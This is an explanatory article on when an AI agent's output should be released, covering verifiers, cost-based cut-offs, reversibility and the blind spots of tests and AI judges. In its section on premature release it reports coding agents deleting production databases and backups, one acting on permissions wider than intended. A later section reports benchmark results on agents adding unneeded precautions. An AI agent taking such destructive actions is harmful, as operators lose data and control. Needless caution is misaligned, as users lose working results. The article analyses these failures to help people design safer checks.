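# Deciding when an AI agent's output is trustworthy enough to act on

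## What a release decision is

A release decision is the choice of whether to let an AI agent's output take effect. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works through a task in many steps, such as writing files, running commands, looking things up and placing orders. Its output might be a code change, a proof, a table of figures or a payment instruction. A person or another program must then use the output, send the agent back to work or hold the output back. This decision is hard because there is usually no correct answer available for comparison, or getting one would take more effort than the task is worth, so the decision depends on a check that is sometimes wrong.

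Statisticians have long studied a simpler case, in which a classifier with a "reject option" may decline to label a doubtful input. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who derived rules for weighing the loss from a mistake against the loss from declining. Later research on "selective prediction" studies how many questions a system answers and how often those answers are wrong. The decision is more complicated for an agent because it can also try again.

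### Proposing, checking and revising

Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, built a small coding example that contains all the parts of a release decision. They took short Python problems from MBPP+, a public benchmark, and selected 100 tests for each problem. A language model writes up to ten programs in a row for each problem. While it does so, 30 of the tests can be used, and the other 70 stay hidden until afterwards.

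Each program is a *candidate*, an output that an agent proposes before anyone relies on it. The 30 open tests are the *verifier*, the fallible check available when deciding whether to release a candidate. In other settings, the verifier may be a second language model acting as judge, or a human reviewer. The 70 hidden tests are the *oracle*, a stronger check that takes more resources to run and labels candidates right or wrong afterwards, when somebody builds or tests a rule. Cho and Sun count a program as right if it passes all 70.

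One of their problems asks for a function that recognises Armstrong numbers, which equal the sum of their own digits when each digit is raised to the power of the number of digits (153 is one, since 1 + 125 + 27 = 153). The first program passed 26 of the 30 open tests. At that point there are three choices:

- *Release* the candidate, which means letting it take effect: merging the code, sending the answer, executing the action.
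- Continue, which means asking for another candidate, usually with the failed tests as feedback.
- *Abstain*, which means ending without a release, by withholding the candidate or handing the task to a person.

The *release rule* is the procedure that turns verifier results into one of these three. One simple rule is to release the first program that passes all 30 open tests, and to abstain if none of the first ten programs does. On the Armstrong problem, this rule would have skipped the first program, which was wrong, and released the second, which passed all 30 open tests and all 70 hidden ones.

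Cho and Sun state the general case as a statistical stopping problem, in which evidence arrives piece by piece and someone must choose when to act on it. At turn *t*, the agent produces a candidate *C<sub>t</sub>* and the verifier returns a score *S<sub>t</sub>*. A rule then outputs *D<sub>t</sub>* = 1 to release the candidate or *D<sub>t</sub>* = 0 to continue. It may use the task and every candidate and score up to that turn. If no candidate has been released by the last permitted turn, the system abstains. The variable *Y<sub>t</sub>* is 1 when the candidate is right and 0 when it is wrong. The difficulty is that the rule never has access to *Y<sub>t</sub>*.

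Working systems choose among similar options. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, whose verifier sorts each draft solution into one of three categories. A correct draft becomes the final output, a draft with minor faults goes to a reviser, and a critically flawed one sends the generator back to the start. The agent can also report failure. In Anthropic's commercial system, a separate grader compares the output with a written rubric, and the possible results listed in Anthropic's *Define outcomes* include "satisfied", "needs_revision", "max_iterations_reached" and "failed". "needs_revision" means the agent continues working. Both "max_iterations_reached" and "failed" correspond to abstaining, provided that nobody downstream uses the unfinished file.

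The decision takes different forms in other kinds of work. In mathematics, the candidate is a proof, the verifier is often another language model that reads it, and release means announcing the result. In data analysis, the candidate is a figure or a report, and the only check may be that the program ran. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) had agents reproduce Eurostat numbers. Under the best of four conditions, 18 of 87 answers that ran without error were wrong. With actions such as payments, release is the act itself. In an example from *RAILS* (2026), a purchasing agent decides that a $40,000 part meets the specification and pays for it.

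Permission and correctness are also separate in payments. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, a user can sign a "closed" mandate for one finalised purchase or an "open" mandate that sets limits, such as a budget, within which the agent may buy while the user is away. Either mandate is evidence of what the user authorised, but not that the purchase is correct, for example that a replacement part fits.

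An agent that is good at finishing tasks may not be good at declining them, which is a reason to keep the release rule outside the agent rather than let the agent decide when to stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of similar tasks, one where the agent should act and one where it should hold back. Average accuracy was 80.6% on the first kind and 59.1% on the second.

The rule also needs a way to handle a verifier that returns no verdict. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) ran a proof-writing system on an open problem in coding theory and required three AI verifiers to approve a proof unanimously. Twelve attempts reached the verifiers. In ten of them, one verifier returned an error or unreadable output, and the software recorded this as a refusal to approve, so no proof could have passed, however good. Withholding the proofs was still the safe response to a broken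 check, but the logs looked the same as if all three verifiers had read and rejected them, so the operators had no sign that anything needed fixing.

### Right or wrong, released or withheld

Once an oracle has labelled the candidates, every outcome falls into one of four cells. In a hypothetical example with 100 tasks and one candidate for each, the rule releases every candidate the verifier accepts and withholds the rest.

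| | Released | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Wrong | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The five candidates at the lower left are the dangerous ones. Each is a *false pass*, a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts, and each is also a *false release*, the release of a wrong candidate. The 15 at the upper right are good work that went unused. Three rates come out of the table, and it is easy to confuse them:

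- The false-pass rate is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts: 5 out of 40, or 12.5%.
- The *failure rate among releases* is the share of released candidates that are wrong: 5 out of 50, or 10%.
- *Coverage* is the share of tasks on which the rule releases something: 50 out of 100, or 50%.

These rates can also change independently. Suppose the next 100 tasks are harder, so that only 20 candidates are right and 80 are wrong. The verifier behaves as before, accepting three quarters of the right candidates (15) and one eighth of the wrong ones (10). The false-pass rate is still 12.5%, but coverage has dropped to 25%, and the failure rate among releases has risen from 10% to 40% because 10 of the 25 released candidates are wrong. Someone who took the 12.5% false-pass rate to mean that about one release in eight would be bad would badly underestimate the failure rate in this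 second batch.

Changing the release rule can change the number of false releases without changing the number of false passes, because a false pass is the verifier's error while a false release is an error of the whole process. If the owner of the first batch releases all 100 candidates regardless of the verifier's results, there are 40 false releases but still only five false passes. If a person instead reviews every pass and catches two of the five false ones, three false releases remain.

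The mathematics agent Aletheia is a real but very small example. In February 2026, two versions of it worked on FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems. For *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians to judge the solutions. Both versions offered solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four, so coverage was 60%. By majority opinion, the experts found two of one version's six solutions wrong or inadequate. They set aside one of the other version's solutions because the agent had misread the question. Counting that one as a failure, the failure rates among released solutions were a third and a sixth. The false-pass rate can't be calculated from these results, because it also requires the number of wrong drafts that the verifier rejected.

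Feng and colleagues defend the four blanks. Expert time for checking proofs is scarce, and they suspect that many researchers would accept fewer solutions if those solutions were more accurate. Their results also show that an oracle, though a better check than the verifier, can be uncertain. On one problem, five of seven experts accepted the proof and two thought it incomplete. Test suites can also be wrong. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, *Veritas* (2026) found that the official tests erred more often by accepting wrong solutions than by rejecting correct ones.

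Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, apply the same thinking to science and treat trust in a computed result as a release decision. They distinguish whether a result is valid from whether the computation finished, the file is intact, and a result exists to be released. Those last three are easier to confirm, but all of them can be true when the number is wrong. *Fail Loudly* (2026) audited 580 data-analysis runs that had scored zero and found that 405 had ended with output that looked normal but was incorrect.

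Acharya and colleagues, who tested their approach on two small workflows with planted faults, also report errors both per result released and per result requested. In the invented table, these rates are 5 out of 50 and 5 out of 100. The rate per result requested can look good simply because a system releases very little. If a system releases nothing, they record the rate per result released as undefined, not as zero. Either rate should be reported with coverage.

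### Feasible and infeasible tasks

The table shows the process at only one moment, so it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of wrong candidate among the 35 that the rule withheld. Some are early drafts on tasks the agent will get right if it keeps going, and others belong to tasks it will never get right. An *infeasible task* is one on which the given agent and verifier never reach a right answer, so any release is wrong. All other tasks are feasible.

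The Armstrong problem was feasible. The first program scored 26 out of 30 and was wrong only because the search had not finished, and one more turn fixed it. Another of Cho and Sun's problems asks whether the words in one list follow the same pattern as the symbols in another, so that "red, green, green" matches "a, b, b". Its programs scored 29 out of 30 on all ten turns, but none was right. Thirty tests can easily miss the awkward cases here, such as lists of unequal length. Anyone judging by the first-turn scores alone would have thought the pattern problem was closer to a solution.

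Another turn may replace a wrong candidate with a right one if the task is feasible, but on an infeasible task it can only produce another wrong candidate and another chance of a false pass. The correct move is therefore to continue on feasible tasks and abstain on infeasible ones, but which kind a task is isn't known when the rule is applied.

Cho and Sun define feasibility for the whole combination of task, agent and verifier, not just the task, so a stronger model can make an infeasible task feasible. In practice, they used a working definition that called a task infeasible if none of its ten programs passed the hidden tests. Of their 178 final test tasks, 30 were infeasible by this definition, though some of those might have counted as feasible with fifty attempts.

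A high score is weak evidence by itself, and even a perfect score may not show that a program is right. Cho and Sun collected 170 high-scoring programs from earlier runs that the hidden tests had shown to be wrong, and 24 of them had passed all 30 open tests. Passing 29 of the 30 open tests does not mean that a program has a 97% chance of being right. *Calibration* means adjusting scores or cut-offs against cases with known outcomes so that they can be interpreted reliably. Cho and Sun's release rule, for instance, is based on how unusual each new score would be among those 170 failures.

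Cho and Sun seek to guarantee a limit on the probability of releasing anything when the task is infeasible. For someone who has to use the output, the failure rate among releases is a more natural measure, and Cho and Sun call it the ultimate practical target. It is harder to control because it also counts wrong candidates released too early on feasible tasks. For example, one of the rules they tested for comparison released a program once the model's confidence in its own text was high enough. On the Armstrong problem, it released the first program, one turn before the correct one.

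## Setting the bar from the costs of being wrong

No candidate is certain to be right, so a release rule needs a maximum acceptable risk of error. A 10% chance of error may be fine for a draft email but far too high for a $40,000 machine part. The limit depends on how much harm a wrong release would do and how much the person who asked for the work would lose if they got nothing usable back.

### The cut-off

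Let *p* be the probability that a candidate is wrong, given the evidence available when deciding. Estimating *p* is a separate problem, so this calculation takes it as known. Let *W* be the harm from leaving the requester without a valid result, including the delay and the hours somebody spends doing the job by hand. Let *I* be the further harm from releasing a wrong candidate, such as a broken checkout page or a false figure that other people build on.

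Acharya and colleagues use these two costs in their release rule for scientific workflows. Releasing a right candidate costs nothing. Releasing a wrong one costs *I* + *W*, because it does harm and the requester still has no valid result. Abstaining costs *W*. The average cost of releasing is therefore

*p*(*I* + *W*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = (*I* + *W*)*p*

and releasing is cheaper than abstaining only when (*I* + *W*)*p* is less than *W*, which means

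*p* < *W*/(*I* + *W*).

Acharya and colleagues set *W* at 30 units, their budget for producing one result, and *I* at 150. The cut-off is then 30/180, or 1/6. A candidate with a 10% chance of being wrong costs 18 units on average to release and 30 to withhold, so the system should release it. At 25%, releasing costs 45 on average, so the system should withhold it. If *I* is 20 times *W*, the cut-off falls to 1/21, a little under 5%.

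The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two costs, *I*/*W*. Withholding a right candidate loses *W*, while withholding a wrong one saves *I*, because the requester wouldn't have a valid result even if it were released. *I*/*W* is therefore the number of right results the owner would give up to prevent one wrong release. People who can't estimate either cost can often say whether that number is closer to five or to a hundred. At a hundred, the cut-off is about 1%.

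Chow set out a least-cost rule with a reject option in a 1957 paper on character recognition, and worked out the general trade-off between errors and rejections in a 1970 paper. In Chow's rule, an error costs 1 and declining to answer costs *c*, so a classifier should answer only if its best label has a probability above 1 − *c* of being right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives a more general cut-off for the probability of error, as the cost of rejecting minus the cost of a correct answer, divided by the cost of an error minus the cost of a correct answer. If rejecting costs *W*, a correct answer costs 0 and an error costs *I* + *W*, the cut-off is again *W*/(*I* + *W*). *W* is easy to count twice here. Someone whose figure of 150 already includes the missing result should use 30/150, or 1/5.

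### When another check is worth buying

Suppose *p* is 0.123 and the costs are the same. Releasing the candidate costs 180 × 0.123 = 22.1 units on average, which is less than 30, so without more evidence it should be released. An available further check catches 80% of wrong candidates and wrongly flags 5% of right ones. Out of 1,000 such candidates, 123 are wrong and 877 are right.

1. The check flags about 98 wrong candidates and 44 right ones, 142 in all. A flagged candidate is therefore 69% likely to be wrong. That is far above 1/6, so the owner withholds it at a cost of 30.
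2. The other 858 candidates pass, and about 25 of them are wrong. A candidate that passes is 2.9% likely to be wrong, so the owner releases it at an average cost of 5.2.
3. Averaged over all 1,000, withholding contributes 4.3 units per candidate and releasing contributes 4.4, for a total of 8.7.

The check lowers the expected loss from 22.1 to 8.7, so it is worth running if doing so adds less than about 13.4 units of loss. This assumes that the 80% holds for candidates that have already passed the original verifier. If the two checks tend to miss the same errors, the new one will catch fewer.

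Acharya and colleagues' program uses the same calculation to decide when to run a validator, their term for an optional extra check. In their development data, the validator caught 84.2% of wrong candidates, raised no false alarms on 110 correct ones and cost 1.98 units. At *p* = 0.123, it would save about 15.5 units, nearly eight times its cost. The conditions were favourable, though, because the same team designed both the faults and the checks.

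A check has no value if its result can't change the decision. The table applies the 80%/5% check to candidates with different starting risks.

| Chance of error before the check | Cheaper choice without the check, and its cost | Expected cost with the check | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release, 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 5% | Release, 9.0 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 12.3% | Release, 22.1 | 8.7 | 13.4 |
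| 16.7% | Either, 30 | 11.25 | 18.75 |
| 40% | Abstain, 30 | 24.9 | 5.1 |
| 60% | Abstain, 30 | 30 | 0 |

If a candidate has a 1% chance of being wrong before the check, a flag raises that chance to only 14%, so the owner should still release it. If the chance starts at 60%, passing the check lowers it to 24%, which is still too high to release. The check is most useful when the initial chance is at the cut-off, where the owner has no reason to prefer either choice.

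The size of the costs matters as well as their ratio. At the cut-off, even a perfect check can save at most *IW*/(*I* + *W*), which is 25 units when the costs are 150 and 30. Acharya and colleagues began with costs of 10 and 2, which give the same cut-off of 1/6, but then a perfect check could save at most 1.67 units, less than the validator's price of 1.98. In a test with those costs, the program released none of the 120 results requested. An earlier risk model used in that test may also have contributed, but the costs alone were enough to make every check appear to cost more than it could save.

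The same method gives the value of sending the agent back to repair its work. If a repair fixes a share *f* of wrong candidates and breaks a share *b* of right ones, it changes the probability of error from *p* to *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*b*. For a flagged candidate with a 69% chance of being wrong, a repair that fixes 80% and breaks 5% lowers the risk to 15.4%. The expected loss from releasing it is then 27.7 units, compared with 30 for abstaining, so the repair is worth at most 2.3 units. If the repair fixes only 70%, the risk is 22.3%, which is above the cut-off, and the repair is worth nothing unless another check follows it.

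### How reversibility changes the cost

The harm *I* depends on what happens between the release and when somebody notices the mistake. If a person reads a draft before sending it and notices the error, a wrong draft mostly wastes the reader's time. Software engineers can use a staged rollout, in which a change goes to a small share of users first and reaches the rest only if nothing breaks. They can also roll back a change by restoring the previous version.

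In an invented example, a wrong change would do 150 units of harm if it reached everyone and stayed there. The owner sends each change to 5% of users first, monitoring catches 90% of wrong changes there, and rolling back adds 5 units of harm. A wrong change that monitoring catches does 0.05 × 150 + 5 = 12.5 units of harm, and one that it misses does the full 150. The average harm from a wrong change is *I* = 0.9 × 12.5 + 0.1 × 150 = 26.25. With *W* still at 30, the cut-off rises from 17% to 53%.

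Most of that gain depends on the monitoring. If it catches only half of the wrong changes, *I* is 81.25 and the cut-off is 27%. At that detection rate, reducing the first stage from 5% to 1% of users raises the cut-off by less than one percentage point. Staged rollout therefore works well for code that crashes visibly but does little for a wrong statistic in a report, which triggers no alarm.

Software teams may be relying more on these later safeguards. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, quotes figures from the web-hosting company Vercel, which said in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of its roughly six million daily deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier. That count includes previews as well as live sites. Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, found in data on 22,000 developers that changes merged without any review had risen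 by 31.3%. Both figures come from vendors. As paddo points out, the data don't connect reviewed changes with later failures, so they can't show that less review caused more incidents.

Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. For these actions the full *I* applies, and every safeguard has to work before release. Making the action reversible is often easier than making the agent more accurate. For instance, "delete" can move files to a holding area for 30 days.

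### Cases of premature release

On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. By the end of the evening he had lost the live system behind DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. Fortune (2026) covered the incident, and Grigorev describes it in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata.

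Grigorev was managing his cloud systems with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes systems to match a written description and records what exists in a "state file". He had changed computers and left that file behind, so Terraform treated the live system as missing and began building duplicates. He stopped it, told the agent to delete the duplicates, and fetched the old file. The agent unpacked the file and proposed running "terraform destroy", which it described as "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates one by one. That seemed logical to him, so he let it run. But the old file described the live platform, so the command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of course submissions, and its automatic backups.

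No person checked Terraform's plan, which lists what it is about to create or delete. Abstaining would have left some duplicates running for a while, so *W* was tiny, while *I* was the loss of the whole platform. If *I* was a thousand times *W*, the cut-off for acting was about a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and a plausible explanation from the agent can't bring the risk that low.

Grigorev also misjudged how reversible the action was, because he assumed the backups would remain after the database was deleted. Amazon's support staff found a copy he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The support plan he bought that night adds about 10% to his cloud bill. He now reads every Terraform plan and runs destructive commands himself. He also keeps backups outside Terraform, and an automated job restores one each night to confirm it works.

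PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, had a similar failure in April 2026. According to its founder, quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, an agent deleted the production database and its volume-level backups with a single call to the cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours. Backups do little to reduce *I* if the same command can delete them.

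In December 2025 a cost-reporting service at Amazon Web Services (AWS) failed in one region. The AI Incident Database's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) carries a report from The Verge, based on the Financial Times, that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage when it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro normally needed approval from two people, but it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than intended. Amazon blames a misconfigured access role rather than AI, and says the same problem could have happened with any tool. It also says that no customers enquired about the interruption. In both accounts, someone had more access than they should have had. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

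A wrong output that gets released can also be advice. In March 2026, Amazon said that one recent incident on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The missing check was whether the wiki page was still current. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four severe incidents in one week, including six hours when shoppers couldn't check out, but nothing published shows that the six-hour failure was the one involving AI. In an internal note, Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, but it denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

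These cases became public because they went badly, so they show how such failures happen and give no indication of how common they are.

### The cost of holding back

An owner who thinks only about cases like these will set the bar too high. Every abstention incurs a loss of *W*, which can grow while people wait. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) describes technical teams rushing to fix security flaws that AI had found, with some of the patches causing system failures. But delaying a patch leaves the service open to attack. If *I* stays at 150 and waiting raises *W* from 30 to 75, the cut-off rises from 1/6 to 1/3, so a patch that was too risky on Monday may be worth releasing on Friday.

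Too much checking is also a problem, and *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) measures how often coding agents do it. The benchmark has 200 pairs of programming tasks drawn from 50 open-source projects. The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one fact that makes a precaution unnecessary. For example, the project may show that a lost file can be regenerated, or the user may say how many test runs are enough. The fact always describes the situation and is never an instruction such as "do not add checks", so the agent has to work out that the precaution is unnecessary.

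Eight models attempted every task three times, for 9,600 runs. An AI judge then looked for precautions that went beyond what the fact allowed. Its verdicts matched human labels on 96.5% of 200 test cases. Even with the fact present, agents took unnecessary precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the model. The effect of adding the fact varied greatly with its type:

| What the fact establishes | Runs with the precaution, fact absent | Runs with the precaution, fact present |
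|---|---|---|
| The failure can't happen | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Someone else is handling the risk | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| How much checking is enough | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user accepts the risk | 54.0% | 19.3% |

Telling an agent how much checking is enough made a large difference, while evidence that someone else was already handling the risk made almost none. This may be partly because limits on checking and decisions to accept a risk appeared in the user's instructions, while most of the other facts were in the project's files, where an agent could more easily overlook them or give them less weight. Whatever the reason, a user who wants an agent to stop after two test runs should say so in the request.

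Ordinary tests don't reveal this problem, since 92.7% of the runs with unnecessary precautions still completed the task. But when Luo and colleagues had 20 experienced developers rate 800 successful runs without knowing which model had produced them, average satisfaction was 2.58 out of 5 for runs with unnecessary precautions and 3.85 for the others. The developers would have accepted 38% of the runs with unnecessary precautions as they stood, compared with 78% of the others. An overly cautious agent can therefore lead a reviewer to hold back a working solution.

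A low rate on this benchmark doesn't necessarily mean good judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 11.2%, partly because it seldom took the precautions even when nothing ruled them out. The benchmark doesn't penalise an agent for skipping a needed precaution, so it measures only one of the two errors that a release rule has to balance.

### When the costs are only roughly known

Most owners can't say whether a wrong release is five times as bad as a missing result or twenty times, but often they don't need to. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the cut-off a case falls. If the true ratio is between 5 and 20, the cut-off is between 16.7% and 4.8%. Anywhere in that range, the owner should release a candidate with a 2% risk and hold back one with a 30% risk.

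The difficult candidates are those in between, and there may be many of them. Acharya and colleagues recalculated what their two risk-based rules would choose at 477 recorded decision points under different cost ratios. At a ratio of 2, neither rule abstained. At 5, with their chosen weights, each abstained 59 times, and at 20 they abstained 410 and 399 times. An owner with a similar workload should find out more about the costs before choosing a cut-off, or add another check for the candidates in between.

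If the owner has to choose now, they should average the costs, not the cut-offs. If *W* is 30 and *I* is equally likely to be 150 or 600, the average *I* is 375 and the cut-off is 30/405, or 7.4%. The midpoint between the two separate cut-offs, 10.7%, is too lenient because it gives too little weight to the possibility of very large harm. With that cut-off, the owner would release a candidate with a 10% risk at an average cost of 40.5 units, when abstaining costs 30.

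A single penalty for errors and a single penalty for declining rarely suit everything an agent does. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the penalty for declining can vary by case. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) handles errors of unequal seriousness by comparing the expected loss from answering with the penalty for declining. A team can approximate both by sorting actions into a few classes, such as documentation edits, live code changes and payments, and giving each class its own cut-off.

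All of these methods still need a usable estimate of *p*. Chow assumed that the probabilities were fully known, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that his rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. If an agent reports a 3% risk when the real figure is 15%, its output will pass a cut-off of 1/21 (about 4.8%) that should have stopped it.

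Error costs are usually unknown in practice, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* notes, so some methods instead limit how much the system may withhold. Such a limit suits a team that can review only so many cases by hand, but it does not protect against a bad batch. If 60 of 100 candidates are wrong and the system may withhold only 30, it has to release at least 70. At most 40 of those can be right, so at least 30 wrong candidates go out however good the verifier is.

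## What the verifier misses

The cut-off in the previous section depends on *p*, the probability that a candidate is wrong, but a verifier returns only a pass or a fail. How much a pass lowers *p* depends on what share of the agent's candidates are right, how often the verifier passes right candidates, and how often it passes wrong ones.

### From a pass to a probability

Suppose 60% of an agent's candidates are right, and the verifier passes 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates:

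1. 600 are right, and 570 of them pass.
2. 400 are wrong, and 80 of them pass.
3. 650 pass in all, and 570 of those are right, which is 87.7%.

A candidate that passes therefore has a 12.3% chance of being wrong. In general, if *q* is the share of candidates that are right, *a* is the share of right ones that pass and *b* is the false-pass rate, then

P(right | pass) = *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

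The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the check, the odds that a candidate is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A pass multiplies them by *a*/*b*, here 95/20 = 4.75, which gives odds of 7.125, or a probability of 87.7%.

Reducing false passes raises the reliability of a pass much more than accepting more good work does. If the verifier passed every correct candidate instead of 95% of them, 88.2% of the candidates it passed would be correct. Halving its false-pass rate to 10% instead would make that share 93.4%. The share also depends on how many candidates are correct before verification. With the original verifier, 97.7% of passed candidates are correct if 90% of all candidates are, but only 67.1% if 30% are.

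A second check with the same rates would multiply the odds by 4.75 again, raising the figure to 97.1%, only if it still catches 80% of the wrong candidates that the first check let through. The table shows what happens to those 80 wrong candidates when the checks share some of their blind spots. In every row, the second check passes 95% of the 570 right candidates, or about 542.

| Share of the 80 wrong candidates that the second check also passes | Wrong candidates left | Share of twice-passed candidates that are right |
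|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent misses) | 16 | 97.1% |
| 50% | 40 | 93.1% |
| 75% | 60 | 90.0% |
| 100% | 80 | 87.1% |

If the second check passes three quarters of the wrong candidates, it adds little more than two percentage points. If it passes them all, it slightly worsens the result, because it rejects only correct candidates. With a cut-off of 1/21, a team could release a candidate that passed two independent checks, but not one that passed two overlapping checks. To find out whether its checks overlap, the team has to run the second on candidates that the first is known to have wrongly passed.

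### Tests and the people who maintain the code

Tests are the usual verifier for code. In March 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of tests with the judgment of the people who would have to maintain the code. The comparison used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. The benchmark accepts a patch if it passes a set of tests.

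METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's issues. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. The maintainers either accepted a patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for each rejection.

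Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% acceptance scores 50%. The adjusted rates were still 24.2 percentage points below the test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points.

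Not all of these rejections are errors by the tests. The maintainers' reasons fall into four groups:

- The patch doesn't fix the issue, or has bugs. This is a false pass.
- The patch breaks other code. This is also a false pass.
- The code is of poor quality, for example because it is verbose or ignores the project's conventions. It may still work perfectly.
- The maintainer rejected the patch for some other reason that the data don't record.

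The share of passing patches that maintainers found faulty is therefore smaller than the share they rejected. Whether poor quality makes a patch wrong depends on what the owner wants. Someone who needs a script to run once can ignore style, but a team that will maintain the code for years may reasonably treat an unreadable patch as wrong, though less harmful than one that corrupts data.

The reasons also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests despite core faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in this area.

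METR lists several limits. Each model had one attempt and no chance to revise after feedback, which human developers normally get, so METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches. It expects better prompting to fix many of the quality problems. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, now more than a year old. Maintainers worked without their usual automated checks and might have recognised some of the human patches. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The unadjusted gap behind the 24-point average probably depends on the reviewer as well as the code. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, and Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each.

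The comparison also assumes that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. METR checked this on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found valid work on only one issue. The sample was not random, and other benchmarks' tests reject good work much more often.

### Tests that are too strict and too weak

SWE-Bench Pro is a harder benchmark of the same kind, with 731 public tasks. The best models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited the tasks and estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% are broken.

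An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times before a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so both figures would exclude any broken tasks among them.

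Some faults make the tests reject correct work. A test may require an implementation detail that the instructions never mention, or the instructions may leave out a requirement or point to the wrong behaviour. Other faults let incomplete work pass because the tests don't cover everything the task asks for. The engineers chose weak coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

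OpenAI attributes part of the problem to the use of tests that developers wrote to confirm one particular change, which can be a poor standard for judging a different solution to the same problem. A company that checks an agent's work with its existing test suite has the same problem, and will withhold good patches if a test is too strict or release bad ones if it is too weak. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which error is occurring. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, in which it had also found serious flaws, but has now withdrawn that recommendation.

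Other verifiers have different blind spots:

| Verifier | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | The program gave the expected results on the tested inputs | Untested inputs, damage elsewhere, poor code |
| AI judge reading an answer | The answer looked correct to the model | Plausible errors, claims it can't check |
| AI judge reading screenshots | The recorded screens looked like success | Unsaved changes, brief errors, anything off screen |
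| Judge that inspects files and databases | The stored result met the listed requirements | Requirements missing from the list |
| Proof checker | The formal proof establishes the formal statement | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |

### AI judges

An AI judge can assess things that are hard to test, such as whether a summary is accurate. Published results often give only its rate of agreement with people, which isn't enough for the calculation above. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write programs that scan code for faults, compared Claude Opus 5 as a judge with the majority view of three human annotators. In the batch with the lowest agreement, the judge and the humans agreed on 89 of 100 items, compared with 92% to 95% in the other five batches. In that batch, the judge accepted 7 of the 37 items that the humans rejected, a false-pass rate of 19%,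 and 59 of the 63 that they approved, or 94%. These rates are very close to the invented ones above. If 60% of candidates are right, about 88% of those this judge passes will be right.

The way a team samples its cases also determines what it can learn from them. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, annotators reviewed 225 answers that the judge had passed and 225 that it had failed, without seeing its verdicts. They found that 22 of the passed answers (9.8%) were wrong and nine of the failed answers were right. These numbers don't directly give the false-pass rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the judge passes, because the sample had equal numbers of passes and failures instead of their natural ratio.

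Judges also make more mistakes on some questions than on others. In tests of phone agents, *iOSWorld* (2026) found that its judge made no errors about individual taps and swipes, which appear in the record, but was wrong 13% to 16% of the time on questions such as whether the agent had summarised something correctly. An average over both kinds of question would make the judge look more reliable on the second kind than it is.

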